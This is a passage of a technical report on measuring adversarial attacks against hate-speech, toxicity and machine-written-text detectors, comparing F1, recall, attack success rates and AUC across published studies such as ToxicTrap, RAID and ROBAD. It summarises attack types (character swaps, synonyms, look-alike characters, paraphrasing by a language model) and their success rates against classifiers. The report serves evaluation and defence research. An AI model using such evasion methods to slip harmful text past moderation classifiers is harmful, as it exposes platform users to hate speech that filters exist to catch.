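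The table gives the results for Perspective. It includes a sixth attack, a version of the second synonym attack that could not change the names of identity groups. The last column is the product of the other two and was calculated for this report.

| Attack on Perspective | Success rate | Of those checked, equivalently hateful | Undetected and equivalently hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59% |
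| Character and word changes | 84.9% | 84.6% | 72% |
| Synonyms, first method | 93.3% | 71.4% | 67% |
| Synonyms, second method | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Second method, group names left alone | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% |

Most of the published percentages cannot come from 30 texts. The 34.8% for paraphrases, for example, matches 8 out of 23 texts. So the annotators' percentages probably cover only the attacks that succeeded, which is the assumption behind the last column. With so few texts, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points (own arithmetic). The gap between paraphrases and the other attacks is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences among the other attacks may well be due to chance.

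Altered texts failed the check mainly because the attacks had changed words for identity groups, which the detectors rely on heavily. Forbidding such changes lowered the success rate against all three detectors. But the share of attempts that produced an undetected, equivalently hateful text rose from 71% to 81% for Perspective, from 90% to 92% for Moderation and from 84% to 95% for TweetHate (own arithmetic). The restricted attack therefore probably gets more of the intended hate past the detectors, despite its lower success rate.

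The paraphrase attack shows how large the correction can be. If it worked as well against the running example as it did against Perspective, it would hide 330 of the 400 detected comments, and only about 115 of those 330 would still be equivalently hateful. The F1 would be 0.18 without correction, 0.25 if the other 215 were relabelled as ordinary, and 0.58 if they were counted as failed attacks (own arithmetic).

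### The replication

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeats the check with only ten texts for each attack and detector, but reports the two criteria separately. For the four unrestricted attacks that change characters or words, 99 of 120 altered texts met both criteria. Twenty no longer targeted the same group, but only three were no longer hateful (my counts, from the published percentages).

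This distinction matters for F1 because a text can fail the test of equivalence and still belong to the class. A post that now attacks a different religion is still hate speech, so a classifier that lets it through has missed it. A post that no longer has a target may only be rude, and wouldn't count as hate speech under the definition both studies use, which requires an attack on people for who they are. The published figures don't separate these cases, so anywhere from 3 to 21 of the 120 texts could have left the class.

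Paraphrases again did badly against Perspective, with 3 of 10 meeting both criteria. The paper is inconsistent about the reason. Its text reports that four of the ten were no longer hateful, but its table lists only four as still hateful. Against OpenAI's detector, 7 of 10 paraphrases passed, compared with 44.4% in the original study, but ten texts are too few to show a change.

The replication used a newer version of OpenAI's detector, and whether it appears to improve on the old one depends on which altered texts one accepts. On the original 120 texts, the success rate of the unrestricted synonym attack rose slightly, from 97.4% to 99.1%. When the attack could not change group names, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. The paper explains that the unrestricted attack often succeeds by altering the words that name the group, in which case the new detector is "plausibly correct" not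 to flag the result. Three of the ten texts checked for that attack had changed target, whereas all ten from the restricted attack remained equivalently hateful. The restricted attack is therefore the better evidence, and it suggests that the detector improved.

The replication also found that six of the 120 original texts scored below Moderation's threshold before anyone altered them, so their passing afterwards is not evidence that the attack worked. The original success rates for Moderation fit a total of 114 texts better than 120 (own arithmetic), so the original researchers probably left those six out.

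### Filtering by machine

Attack programs can produce far more texts than people can read. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 versions of six attacks on toxicity detectors and built an automatic filter for the results. Some of the unfiltered examples were plainly invalid. For instance, one attack turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into one about "capable geeks".

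After each step of the filter, people rated a random sample of 200 texts:

| Step | Texts left | Toxic, by human rating | Natural, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

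Not all of the 72% of texts that were removed were invalid. About two-thirds of them were duplicates, and raters judged only 11.5% of the raw texts non-toxic. If the same share of the 200 newly missed comments in the running example had stopped being hateful, the corrected F1 would be 0.456 instead of 0.444 (own arithmetic). This correction is much smaller than the one for the paraphrases.

The last step of the filter kept a text only if a language model and a toxicity classifier both judged it toxic. I calculate from the human ratings that this step removed about 33,000 non-toxic texts but also about 104,000 toxic ones. These figures are rough because each rating rests on 200 texts. Any filter that relies on toxicity classifiers has this weakness, since the toxic texts it is most likely to remove are well-disguised insults. Tests on the remaining texts could make detectors look more robust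 than they are. Zhu and colleagues make the human ratings available for every step, so readers can estimate both kinds of error.

### A hateful post that the classifier calls offensive

Suppose the running example has the same three classes as Davidson and colleagues' tweets (hateful, offensive and neither), and an attack changes 200 predictions for hateful comments. Only the hateful row of the confusion matrix changes:

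| | Classified as hateful | Classified as offensive | Classified as neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (500), before the attack | 400 | 70 | 30 |
| Hateful (500), after the attack | 200 | 220 | 80 |
| Offensive (2,000) | 150 | 1,750 | 100 |
| Neither (7,500) | 50 | 100 | 7,350 |

The hateful class still has 200 false positives, so its F1 falls from 0.727 to 0.444, as it did with two classes. But the classifier now labels 150 of the 200 newly missed comments offensive. If the platform removes both hateful and offensive comments, it removed 470 of the 500 hateful comments before the attack and removes 420 after it. If all 200 had gone to the "neither" class, F1 would also have been 0.444, but the platform would have removed only 270 (all figures are my own arithmetic).

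The F1 of the hateful class can't distinguish these two outcomes, and neither can a test that merges the other two classes. If the platform leaves offensive comments up, or only hides them from children, the distinction matters less and most of the 200 are real misses.

The attack also adds false positives to the offensive class, as it did to the ordinary class in the two-class example. They rise from 170 to 320, and the F1 of the offensive class falls from

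3,500 / (3,500 + 170 + 250) = 0.893

to 3,500 / 4,070, or 0.860, although the classifier treats every offensive comment as before. Someone who looked only at this score might think that the attack had hidden some offensive comments.

This side effect is useful to a reader who wants to know where the missed texts went. In a one-class attack on a fixed classifier, the number of additional texts in the offensive class is

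2TP × (1/F' − 1/F),

where TP, F and F' are the true positives, clean F1 and attacked F1 of the offensive class. Here that gives 3,500 × (1/0.860 − 1/0.893), or about 150. The result is a net figure, since an attack can also move texts out of the offensive class.

With three classes, it is hard to separate whether the original label is still valid from how harmful the new prediction is. An attack that replaces the name of an ethnic group with a general insult may turn a hateful comment into an offensive one, which makes "offensive" the correct prediction. If that happened to 50 of the 150 comments whose prediction changed to offensive, the corrected F1 would be 0.471 for the hateful class and 0.874 for the offensive class (own arithmetic).

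### Attacks that must reach the harmless class

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, took account of where the text ends up. Their attack, ToxicTrap, starts from toxic texts that the detector classifies correctly and changes words or characters until it reaches a goal. For detectors that assign one class to each text, the goal is

f(x) ≠ benign and f(x′) = benign,

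where f is the detector, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Turning "hate" into "offensive" therefore doesn't count as a success. In the example above, such a rule would credit the attack with 50 of the 200 changed predictions, while the F1 of the hateful class would count all 200.

The rule also counts successes the same way whether the original text was hateful or offensive. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the recommended version of ToxicTrap succeeded in 72.2% of cases. But the test set contained 1,897 offensive tweets and only 145 hateful ones, so hateful tweets made up about 7% of the toxic texts. The attack could have reached the same overall rate whether it failed on every hateful tweet or succeeded on every one (own arithmetic). A separate rate for each original class would show how often it succeeded on hateful tweets.

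Detectors that assign several labels at once need a stricter rule, because a comment can be both an insult and a threat. ToxicTrap then requires three things:

- the detector did not assign the label "benign" to the original text
- it does assign that label to the altered text
- it assigns none of the toxic labels to the altered text.

An attack can fail by this rule and still seriously impair the detection of one label. Suppose a detector correctly labels 100 comments as both insults and threats. An attack removes both labels from 20 comments and only the threat label from another 60. Its success rate is 20%, but the detector recognizes only 20 of the 100 threats. With no false positives, the F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.33 for threats and to 0.89 for insults (own arithmetic). A platform that removes every toxic comment would care most about the success rate, while one that sends threats to a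 specialist team would care more about the F1 for threats.

The rule also counts an attack as failed when the altered text loses all its toxic labels but the detector doesn't assign "benign" either. A filter that acts only on toxic labels would still let that text through.

The recommended attack succeeded in 98.8% of cases against a detector with several labels, 99.3% against one with two classes, and 72.2% against one with three. These rates don't show that having three classes makes a detector harder to fool, because the first two detectors were DistilBERT models trained on Wikipedia comments, while the third was a BERT model trained on tweets. A more thorough search for changes also raised the three-class figure to 90.1%, but used about nine times as many queries to the detector.

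These rates don't measure how many of the altered texts were still toxic. Two-thirds of the raw texts that Zhu and colleagues later collected came from versions of ToxicTrap. If ToxicTrap's texts were toxic as often as those in the whole collection, the three rates would fall to about 87%, 88% and 64% (own calculation).

Some original labels are also doubtful. Bespalov and colleagues print an example tweet by someone whose neighbours hate him for smoking weed and playing loud "ghetto" music. The dataset labels it toxic. After the attack replaced "weed" with "pot", the detector called the tweet benign. The rule counts this as a successful attack, and an F1 calculation would count it as a missed toxic text, but many readers would agree with the detector that the altered tweet is benign.

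## Recall, attack success rate and detection at a fixed false-positive rate

ToxicTrap's success rates and the F1 of the hateful class differ partly because they divide by different numbers. The same is true of the other measures that researchers use instead of per-class F1. The table applies the main ones to the running example, in which an attack hides 200 of the 400 detected hateful comments and exposes none of the 100 that the classifier already missed. L is the number of detected comments that become missed. (All values are own arithmetic, and the assumptions behind the AUC figures follow below.)

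| Measure | Formula | Denominator | Clean | Attacked | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hateful class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,100, then 900 | 0.727 | 0.444 | Ordinary comments correctly passed |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 500 hateful comments | 0.80 | 0.40 | False alarms |
| Attack success rate | L / clean TP | 400 detected comments | none | 50% | False alarms and comments missed from the start |
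| Recall at a false-positive rate of 2.1% | TP / (TP + FN), with the threshold set to give that rate | 500 hateful comments | 0.80 | 0.40 | Results at other thresholds |
| AUC | Correctly ranked pairs / all pairs | 4,750,000 pairs | 0.889 | 0.494 to 0.885 | The threshold |

### Recall, sometimes under the name of accuracy

Recall directly measures misses. Here it falls by 0.40 because the classifier misses another 200 of the 500 hateful comments. But a classifier can raise its recall by flagging comments indiscriminately, so a reader also needs the false-positive rate.

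Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, report recall but call it accuracy. They attacked five classifiers by replacing words in offensive tweets and define accuracy as the percentage of offensive tweets that a classifier labels offensive. Their numbers fit this definition. The main test set has 240 offensive tweets and 620 others, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have an ordinary accuracy of 72% (own arithmetic), yet none of the five scored above 69% on the unaltered tweets.

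In the worst case, the attack lowered recall from 69% to 23%. Rusert and colleagues describe this as a drop of 46 points or 67%, and the 67% is the detection loss.

Which classifier looks most robust can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate. Under one version of the attack, a BERT-based classifier called NULI lost 26 points on average and Perspective lost 27. But NULI started from 61% and Perspective from 68%, so NULI lost 43% of its detections and Perspective 39% (own arithmetic). The two averages also come from partly different attacks, because the attacker chose words with the help of a classifier other than the one under attack. On the two helper classifiers used against both, Perspective lost less in points too, 24.5 against NULI's 28.5 (own arithmetic).

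Some of the drops in recall are negative. Adding spaces, one of the attacks from the 2018 study, raised NULI's recall from 61% to 67%, which means it caught about 14 more offensive tweets (own arithmetic). NULI splits run-together text into words before classifying it, which explains why the attack failed but not why recall rose. Perhaps NULI treats odd spacing as a sign of offence, and would also flag harmless tweets that have it.

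### What a success rate divides by

The attack success rate usually covers only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, which in the running example gives 200 out of 400. Other ways of counting give very different rates for the same attack (own arithmetic):

| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detected comments that become missed | 400 detected comments | 50% |
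| Detected comments that become missed | 500 hateful comments | 40% |
| All hateful comments missed after the attack | 500 hateful comments | 60% |
| Detected comments that become missed | 10,000 comments in the test | 2% |

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) defines attack success rate in two ways. In the introduction it is a percentage of all labelled sentences, and in the experiments it is a percentage of correct predictions. The results agree with the second definition. On one set of film reviews, a BERT classifier got 80.6% of the unaltered sentences right, and the attack had a success rate of 82.1%. Under the first definition the rate could not exceed 80.6%, because an attack succeeds only by turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

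Xu and colleagues also tested their attack on hate speech detection, where it succeeded against BERT in 92.1% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often hate speech evaded BERT, because it also counts harmless texts that the attack made BERT label hateful.

### "Adversarial accuracy"

Some papers subtract the attack success rate from 100% and call the result adversarial accuracy. One is *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence in which a language model rewrites each text before classification to undo any disguise. The term suggests the share of attacked texts that are classified correctly, but the result equals that share only if the success rate covers all texts and counts those misclassified before the attack as successes.

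In the running example, the usual success rate gives an adversarial accuracy of 50%. The classifier gets only 40% of the hateful comments right after the attack, because it had already missed 20% of them, and its accuracy on the whole test set is 95%. The first two figures are related by

attacked recall = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate),

provided that no missed text becomes detected. If the attack alters every class, the same formula holds with accuracy in place of recall. For Xu and colleagues' film reviews, adversarial accuracy would be 17.9% and accuracy on the attacked reviews about 14.4% (own arithmetic).

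Gupta and colleagues define the success rate as a percentage of "instances", without making clear whether these include texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The ambiguity matters most for poor classifiers. On a task with three possible labels, the defence with the best adversarial accuracy in their comparison was hardly better than guessing on unaltered text. Suppose such a classifier gets 35% of unaltered texts right and the attack flips 30% of those. The usual success rate counts only texts that the classifier first got right, so it gives an adversarial accuracy of 70%, but the classifier gets only 24.5% of all attacked texts right (own arithmetic). Gupta and colleagues print clean accuracy next to adversarial accuracy, so a reader can spot the problem.

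### F1, recall and success rate for the same test

Few papers report all three measures together. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) does so for a classifier that labels medical articles by type, such as randomized trials or case reports. In the harshest test, the researchers replaced the diseases, drugs and other topical terms in all 33,205 test articles with different ones and added random edits. The study type stayed the same, so a good classifier should have kept its labels.

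This isn't a one-class attack, and the scores are micro-averages over all labels. But the success rate is defined in the usual way, as the share of correctly assigned labels that the classifier no longer assigns after the change. The table shows the original classifier and three versions that Ming and colleagues trained to rely less on an article's topic.

| Training | F1, clean to altered | Fall in F1 | Recall, clean to altered | Relative fall in recall (own arithmetic) | Success rate |
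|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.668 to 0.573 | 0.095 | 0.658 to 0.513 | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| Topical terms masked | 0.668 to 0.601 | 0.067 | 0.680 to 0.562 | 17.4% | 20.6% |
| Penalty for recognizing the topic | 0.671 to 0.576 | 0.095 | 0.677 to 0.533 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 to 0.604 | 0.067 | 0.691 to 0.575 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The original classifier lost a quarter of its correct labels, but someone who read only the fall in F1 would think it had lost about a tenth. By every measure, masking helped and the penalty alone made little difference.

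The success rate is higher than the relative fall in recall because it counts only the true labels that the classifier stopped finding after the changes. The changes also led the classifier to find some labels it had missed before, which offset part of the fall in recall. For the original classifier, these newly found labels come to about 2 of every 100 true labels, or 6% of those it had missed (own arithmetic).

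Converting F1 to detection loss gives 20% for the original classifier instead of 22%. The conversion assumes a constant number of false positives, but the changes affected every article and removed about 12% of the false positives (own arithmetic).

### Combining success with similarity

A success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change the text. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the computed similarity between the altered sentence and the original was above 0.8. By that rule, a hateful text that gets past the classifier with a similarity of 0.79 is a failed attack, but it still counts as a false negative in recall and F1 if readers find it hateful.

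Przybyła and colleagues object to requiring a minimum similarity between the original and altered text because nobody knows where to set it, especially for misinformation, where a few changed words may make a story more or less credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, therefore has no such minimum. It counts only alterations that change the classifier's decision and gives each a quality score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no visible change.

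The score draws on two kinds of similarity. A language model trained to compare sentences rates how well the meaning survives, and a second measure compares the characters:

character score = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text).

One of their examples changes "approaching" to "coming" in a false headline about radioactive dust after a fire. This takes seven edits in a headline of 67 characters, so the character score is 0.90 (own arithmetic). Combining the measures is useful because each covers a weakness of the other. A look-alike symbol may confuse a language model but changes only one character, while adding "not" also takes few edits but reverses the meaning.

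The score is good for comparing attacks because it gives more credit to those that change the text less. But it combines how often an attack succeeds with how closely the altered texts resemble the originals, so a reader can't convert it into a number of missed texts. Recall is more informative about an attack's effect on a classifier.

### Setting the false-positive rate first

These measures are hard to compare across classifiers with different thresholds. One classifier may keep more of its recall under attack only because its threshold is low, which also causes many false alarms. Researchers can remove this difference by setting each classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, say 5%, on unaltered texts from outside the attacked class. They then keep the threshold fixed and measure recall on altered texts from the attacked class.

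In the running example, the existing threshold gives a false-positive rate of 2.1%, so recall at that rate is 0.80 before the attack and 0.40 after it. Fixing the false-positive rate helps when comparing the classifier with a second one or evaluating a defence. The bad defence described earlier catches every hateful comment by flagging half of the ordinary ones. To flag only 2.1% of ordinary comments, it would need a higher threshold, and its recall would fall.

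*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for programs that detect machine-written text, measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate. It collects about 15,000 texts by people and 509,000 by 11 language models, then alters them in 11 ways. It tests 12 detectors, each with a threshold meant to flag 5% of the human texts. Its "accuracy" score is recall, the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

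| Detector | Unaltered | Look-alike characters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 80.3 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 47.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 21.3 | 79.4 | 72.9 |

Look-alike characters reduced Originality's detections by 89% (own arithmetic) but hardly affected GPTZero. Paraphrasing made text easier for Originality to detect. Dugan and colleagues suspect that some attacks make a text more like a detector's training data.

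F1 would have been a poor measure here, because 97% of the unaltered texts are machine-written. A detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.99, higher than Originality's 0.92 (own arithmetic). Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the proportion of machine-written texts.

Fixing the false-positive rate works only if the detector can reach the chosen rate. ZeroGPT could not go below 16.9%, so its recall of 65.5% on unaltered text is not comparable with GPTZero's 66.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

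The choice of human texts used to set the threshold also matters. Dugan and colleagues write that they used the human-written portion of the dataset. The full collection has 6,287,820 texts, exactly 12 times the number of unaltered ones (own arithmetic), so it must also contain altered versions of the human texts. If these helped to set the threshold, the 5% false-positive rate is an average over altered and unaltered human texts, and the rate for unaltered human texts alone could be higher or lower. A test of a one-class attack should use only the unaltered human texts.

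The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the RAID benchmark. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports that its detector caught 99.0% of the machine-written texts in RAID's hidden test set at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 96.6% at 1%. Another public detector caught 99.8% at 5%. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) compares seven detectors on RAID at a target false-positive rate of 5%. It groups the altered texts by the share of words or word pieces that the attack changed, which helps distinguish a detector that fails after light editing from one that fails only after heavy editing.

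### AUC can stay high while detection collapses

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text of the attacked class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

AUC covers every threshold, so it can change little when a classifier fails at the threshold in use. Suppose that in the running example the scores of the 200 false alarms are spread evenly among those of the 400 detected hateful comments. Suppose also that the scores of the 100 missed comments are spread evenly among those of the 9,300 ordinary comments that pass. AUC is then 0.889. If an attack lowers the scores of all 400 detected comments to just below the threshold, recall and F1 fall to zero. But those 400 comments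 still score higher than every ordinary comment that passes, so AUC falls only to 0.881 (own arithmetic).

An attack that hides only 200 of the 400 comments can have a much larger effect on AUC. Recall is 0.40 wherever the hidden comments end up, but AUC is 0.885 if they are just below the threshold and 0.494 if they are below every ordinary comment (own arithmetic).

AUC is useful here because it distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the operator could lower the threshold slightly and catch the 200 comments again with few more false alarms, at least until attackers adapted. In the second, she would have to flag every ordinary comment to catch them.

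Real detectors show the same effect. Mady and colleagues trained some versions of their detector on text cleaned of disguises such as look-alike characters. When they tested two of these versions on RAID without cleaning the test texts, the AUCs were still 95.8% and 97.3%. But they report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector trained this way caught only 11% of the texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with invisible spaces. The best version, whose training data included disguised texts and which cleaned each text before classifying it, caught 97% of both kinds, with an AUC of 99.6%.

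The AUC is high partly because it averages over 12 kinds of text, only two of which were difficult for the detector. If AUC for the other ten was about 99.5%, the two difficult kinds averaged roughly 77% in one version and 86% in the other (own estimate). Even these figures would suggest a weakened detector, not one that misses nearly everything.

### One number or two

Dugan and colleagues argue that every study of detectors should fix and state the false-positive rate. They found that detectors reached the high accuracies cited in widely shared reports only at similarly high false-positive rates. In their field, a false positive can get an innocent person disciplined. F1 has two advantages. It is a single familiar number, and if the attacked class is rare, it is low for a classifier that flags everything.

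F1 does penalize over-flagging, but by an amount that nobody chose. If a defence catches additional hateful comments, F1 rises as long as the number of new false alarms per additional catch stays below

2/F − 1,

where F is the score without the defence (the limit equals 1/F∗). In the running example, this is 1.75 false alarms before the attack and 3.5 after it. If the attack had hidden 90% of the detected comments, it would be 17.5 (own arithmetic). A false alarm does a user the same harm in all three cases. The more damage the attack has done, the more false alarms a defence can add and still improve F1.

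Recall and the false-positive rate keep the two errors apart and let the reader decide how to weigh them. They also contain more information. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate φ, F1 follows from

F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + φ(1 − π)].

For the attacked classifier this gives 0.04 / 0.09, or 0.444. Both rates can't be recovered from F1 alone. Reporting the two rates separately doesn't always produce a ranking of defences, since one may have better recall and another fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy combines the rates into one number, but it also gives them fixed weights.

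Fixing the false-positive rate makes it possible to rank detectors again, but the result can be unstable when the rate is low. With 1,000 ordinary texts and a rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten or so texts with the highest scores. When Mady and colleagues trained one version of their detector three times with different random starting points, recall at a 1% false-positive rate varied by 10.7 points. They therefore treat differences of a few points between versions as only indicative.

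A study of a one-class attack on a fixed classifier only needs to report recall before and after the attack, and the false-positive rate once. For defences, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a fairer measure than F1 if the test has enough ordinary texts to set the threshold reliably. However, some classifiers return only a label, and some operators never change the vendor's threshold. In these cases, a study should report recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, because nobody runs the system at the ideal one.

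## Comparing F1 drops across datasets, models and attacks

An attack can remove the same share of two classifiers' correct detections and still lower their F1 scores by different amounts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful comments and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and an attack hides half of the hateful comments it had caught. The table shows F1 for four test sets that differ only in the share of comments that are hateful (own arithmetic).

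| Prevalence | Clean F1 | Attacked F1 | Fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.923 | 0.600 | 0.323 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.857 | 0.545 | 0.312 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.632 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 41% |
| 1% | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.122 | 46% |

The attack seems to do the most damage on the balanced set if the F1 drop is measured in points, but on the set where only 1% of comments are hateful if it is measured as a share of the clean score. The detection loss is 50% in every row.

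The scores come from the formula in the previous section, F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + φ(1 − π)], where π is prevalence, R is recall and φ is the false-positive rate. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that prevalence affects precision but neither recall nor the false-positive rate. On the balanced set, the classifier raises 5 false alarms for every 100 hateful comments. At 1% prevalence, it raises 495 for every 100, because there are 99 ordinary comments for each hateful one (own arithmetic).

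F1 can change greatly with the share of positive cases, even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated F1 for a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It fell from 0.842 when half of the cases were positive to 0.016 when one in a thousand was.

### Restating results at a common prevalence

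A reader who only wants to compare attacks can convert each pair of scores to a detection loss, which doesn't depend on prevalence. To compare the F1 scores themselves, she has to restate them as if both test sets had the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula for this. It multiplies the false positives by

k = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)],

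where π is the prevalence in the test set and π₀ the reference prevalence. For a one-class attack, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the clean TP, FP and FN from the study, along with the prevalence of its test set.
2. Choose a reference prevalence and compute k.
3. Compute the restated clean score, 2TP / (2TP + k × FP + FN).
4. Compute the restated attacked score with the new TP and FN and the same k × FP.

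In the running example, restating the scores at a prevalence of 50% makes k equal to 1/19, so the 200 false alarms count as 10.5. This raises the clean F1 from 0.727 to 0.879, and the F1 after an attack that hides half of the detected comments from 0.444 to 0.563 (own arithmetic).

If a study reports only F1, recall and prevalence, the false positives per hateful text are 2R/F − R − 1, and the restated score is

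2R / [1 + R + k(2R/F − R − 1)].

F1 and prevalence alone aren't enough to calculate F1 at a different prevalence. The second classifier from an earlier example, which detected 333 comments and raised 83 false alarms, had the same F1 as the first, 0.727. At 50% prevalence, its F1 would be 0.795 and the first classifier's would be 0.879 (own arithmetic).

One could also discard texts at random until the test set has the desired prevalence, but the result then depends on which texts are discarded. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. Their formula gave almost the same values as an average over 1,000 random draws.

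The choice of reference prevalence matters more. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positive cases, restating scores at a prevalence of 50% produced model rankings closer to those from AUC than to those from the original scores. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise a reference close to the actual prevalence if the metric is to keep its original properties. For a moderation system, the natural reference is the share of hateful posts on the platform, if an estimate is available.

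*Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same correction but writes it with symbols that usually stand for rates, although in its derivation they mean shares of all texts. In the running example, the clean F1 restated at a prevalence of 1% is 0.41, but someone who mistakenly put the recall and false-positive rate into that formula would get 0.84 (own arithmetic).

Restating adjusts for how many ordinary texts there are, but not for what they are like. Baygin and colleagues warn that in real data the two classes rarely stay the same when prevalence changes. Most of the Davidson tweets outside the hate class are offensive, and a classifier will wrongly flag a larger share of those than of harmless tweets, so no formula can predict its false-positive rate on a platform where most posts are harmless.

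### Points lost and shares lost

Even at the same prevalence, losing the same share of detections lowers F1 by different amounts if the classifiers had different F1 scores before the attack. When an attack hides half of the detections, a classifier with a clean F1 of 0.90 falls to 0.581 and one with 0.50 falls to 0.286. The better classifier loses more F1 in absolute terms (0.319 against 0.214) but a smaller share of its clean score (35% against 43%).

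If two classifiers lose the same share of their detections, and that share is below 100%, the one with the higher clean F1 loses more points but a smaller share of its score (own derivation from the formula for attacked F1). Ranking by points lost therefore favours classifiers with low clean F1, and ranking by relative fall favours those with high clean F1.

In Gröndahl and colleagues' results, the CNN+GRU lost a larger share of its detections on the dataset where its F1 fell by fewer points. Adding harmless words lowered its F1 from 0.69 to 0.14 on the tweets of which 17% were hateful, and from 0.43 to 0.01 on those of which 6% were hateful. The first fall is larger in points, 0.55 against 0.42. The second is larger in relative terms, 98% against 80%, and its detection loss is also larger, 98% against 86% (own arithmetic).

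### ROBAD, a study that reports relative drops

*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) reports the relative fall in F1, calculated as above, for classifiers that detect bad actors, such as vandals on Wikipedia and fake reviewers on Yelp. These programs classify a user by the sequence of their most recent posts. The attack adds one more post, written by a language model or by PETGEN, a text generator designed for such attacks.

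The table shows the results on Yelp, with all relative drops recalculated from the scores for this report. FT-Defense and MDA-Defense are existing defences, and ROBAD is the new detector.

| Detector | Clean F1 | After PETGEN | Relative drop | After LLaMA | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 0.675 | 0.641 | 5.0% | 0.628 | 7.0% |
| TIES | 0.683 | 0.661 | 3.2% | 0.659 | 3.5% |
| F-BERT | 0.601 | 0.587 | 2.3% | 0.571 | 5.0% |
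| FT-Defense | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.9% | 0.652 | 0.6% |
| MDA-Defense | 0.688 | 0.673 | 2.2% | 0.664 | 3.5% |
| ROBAD | 0.708 | 0.700 | 1.1% | 0.682 | 3.7% |

These scores don't support He and colleagues' claim that ROBAD had the lowest drop across the attacks. ROBAD has the highest F1 in every column, but three other detectors have a smaller drop under the LLaMA attack. Under PETGEN, whether ROBAD or FT-Defense has the smaller drop depends on what looks like a typing error. FT-Defense's clean F1 is 0.656 in two of the paper's tables and 0.665 in the table of relative drops. Its drop is 2.3%, twice ROBAD's, if 0.665 is correct, but 0.9%, smaller than ROBAD's, if 0.656 is.

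The paper doesn't state which class its F1 is for. On the Wikipedia data, where half of the 794 users are vandals, ROBAD has a precision of 0.615 and a recall of 0.820. When the classes are equal in size, a classifier that does better than guessing can't have a macro-averaged precision below its macro-averaged recall. The scores must therefore be for one class, presumably the bad actors (own derivation).

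If so, ROBAD wrongly flags about 51% of the benign Wikipedia users. A program that flagged every user would have an F1 of 0.667 on this balanced set. ROBAD scores 0.701, and three of the other five detectors score below 0.667 (own arithmetic). Small drops are weak evidence of robustness for detectors like these, because an attacker can't evade a program that flags every user.

Prevalence also affects the ranking of detectors by F1. He et al. mention an estimate that about 5% of Facebook's active users in 2019 were fake accounts. If 5% of users in the Wikipedia data were vandals, and recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, ROBAD's F1 would be about 0.14, and it would rank fifth of the six detectors instead of first. TIES, which catches fewer vandals but wrongly flags only 29% of benign users, would rank first, with 0.18 (own arithmetic). ROBAD might do better with a higher threshold,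 but the published scores are for only one threshold.

### When the attacker can choose

Studies often try several attacks and report the average. Suppose two attacks on the running example each hide 120 of the 400 detected comments, or 30%. Either one alone lowers F1 from 0.727 to 0.571, so the average and the lower of the two scores are both 0.571. If the attacks hide different comments, an attacker who can pick the better one for each comment hides 240, and F1 falls to 0.372. If they hide the same 120, F1 stays at 0.571 even when the attacker can choose (own arithmetic).

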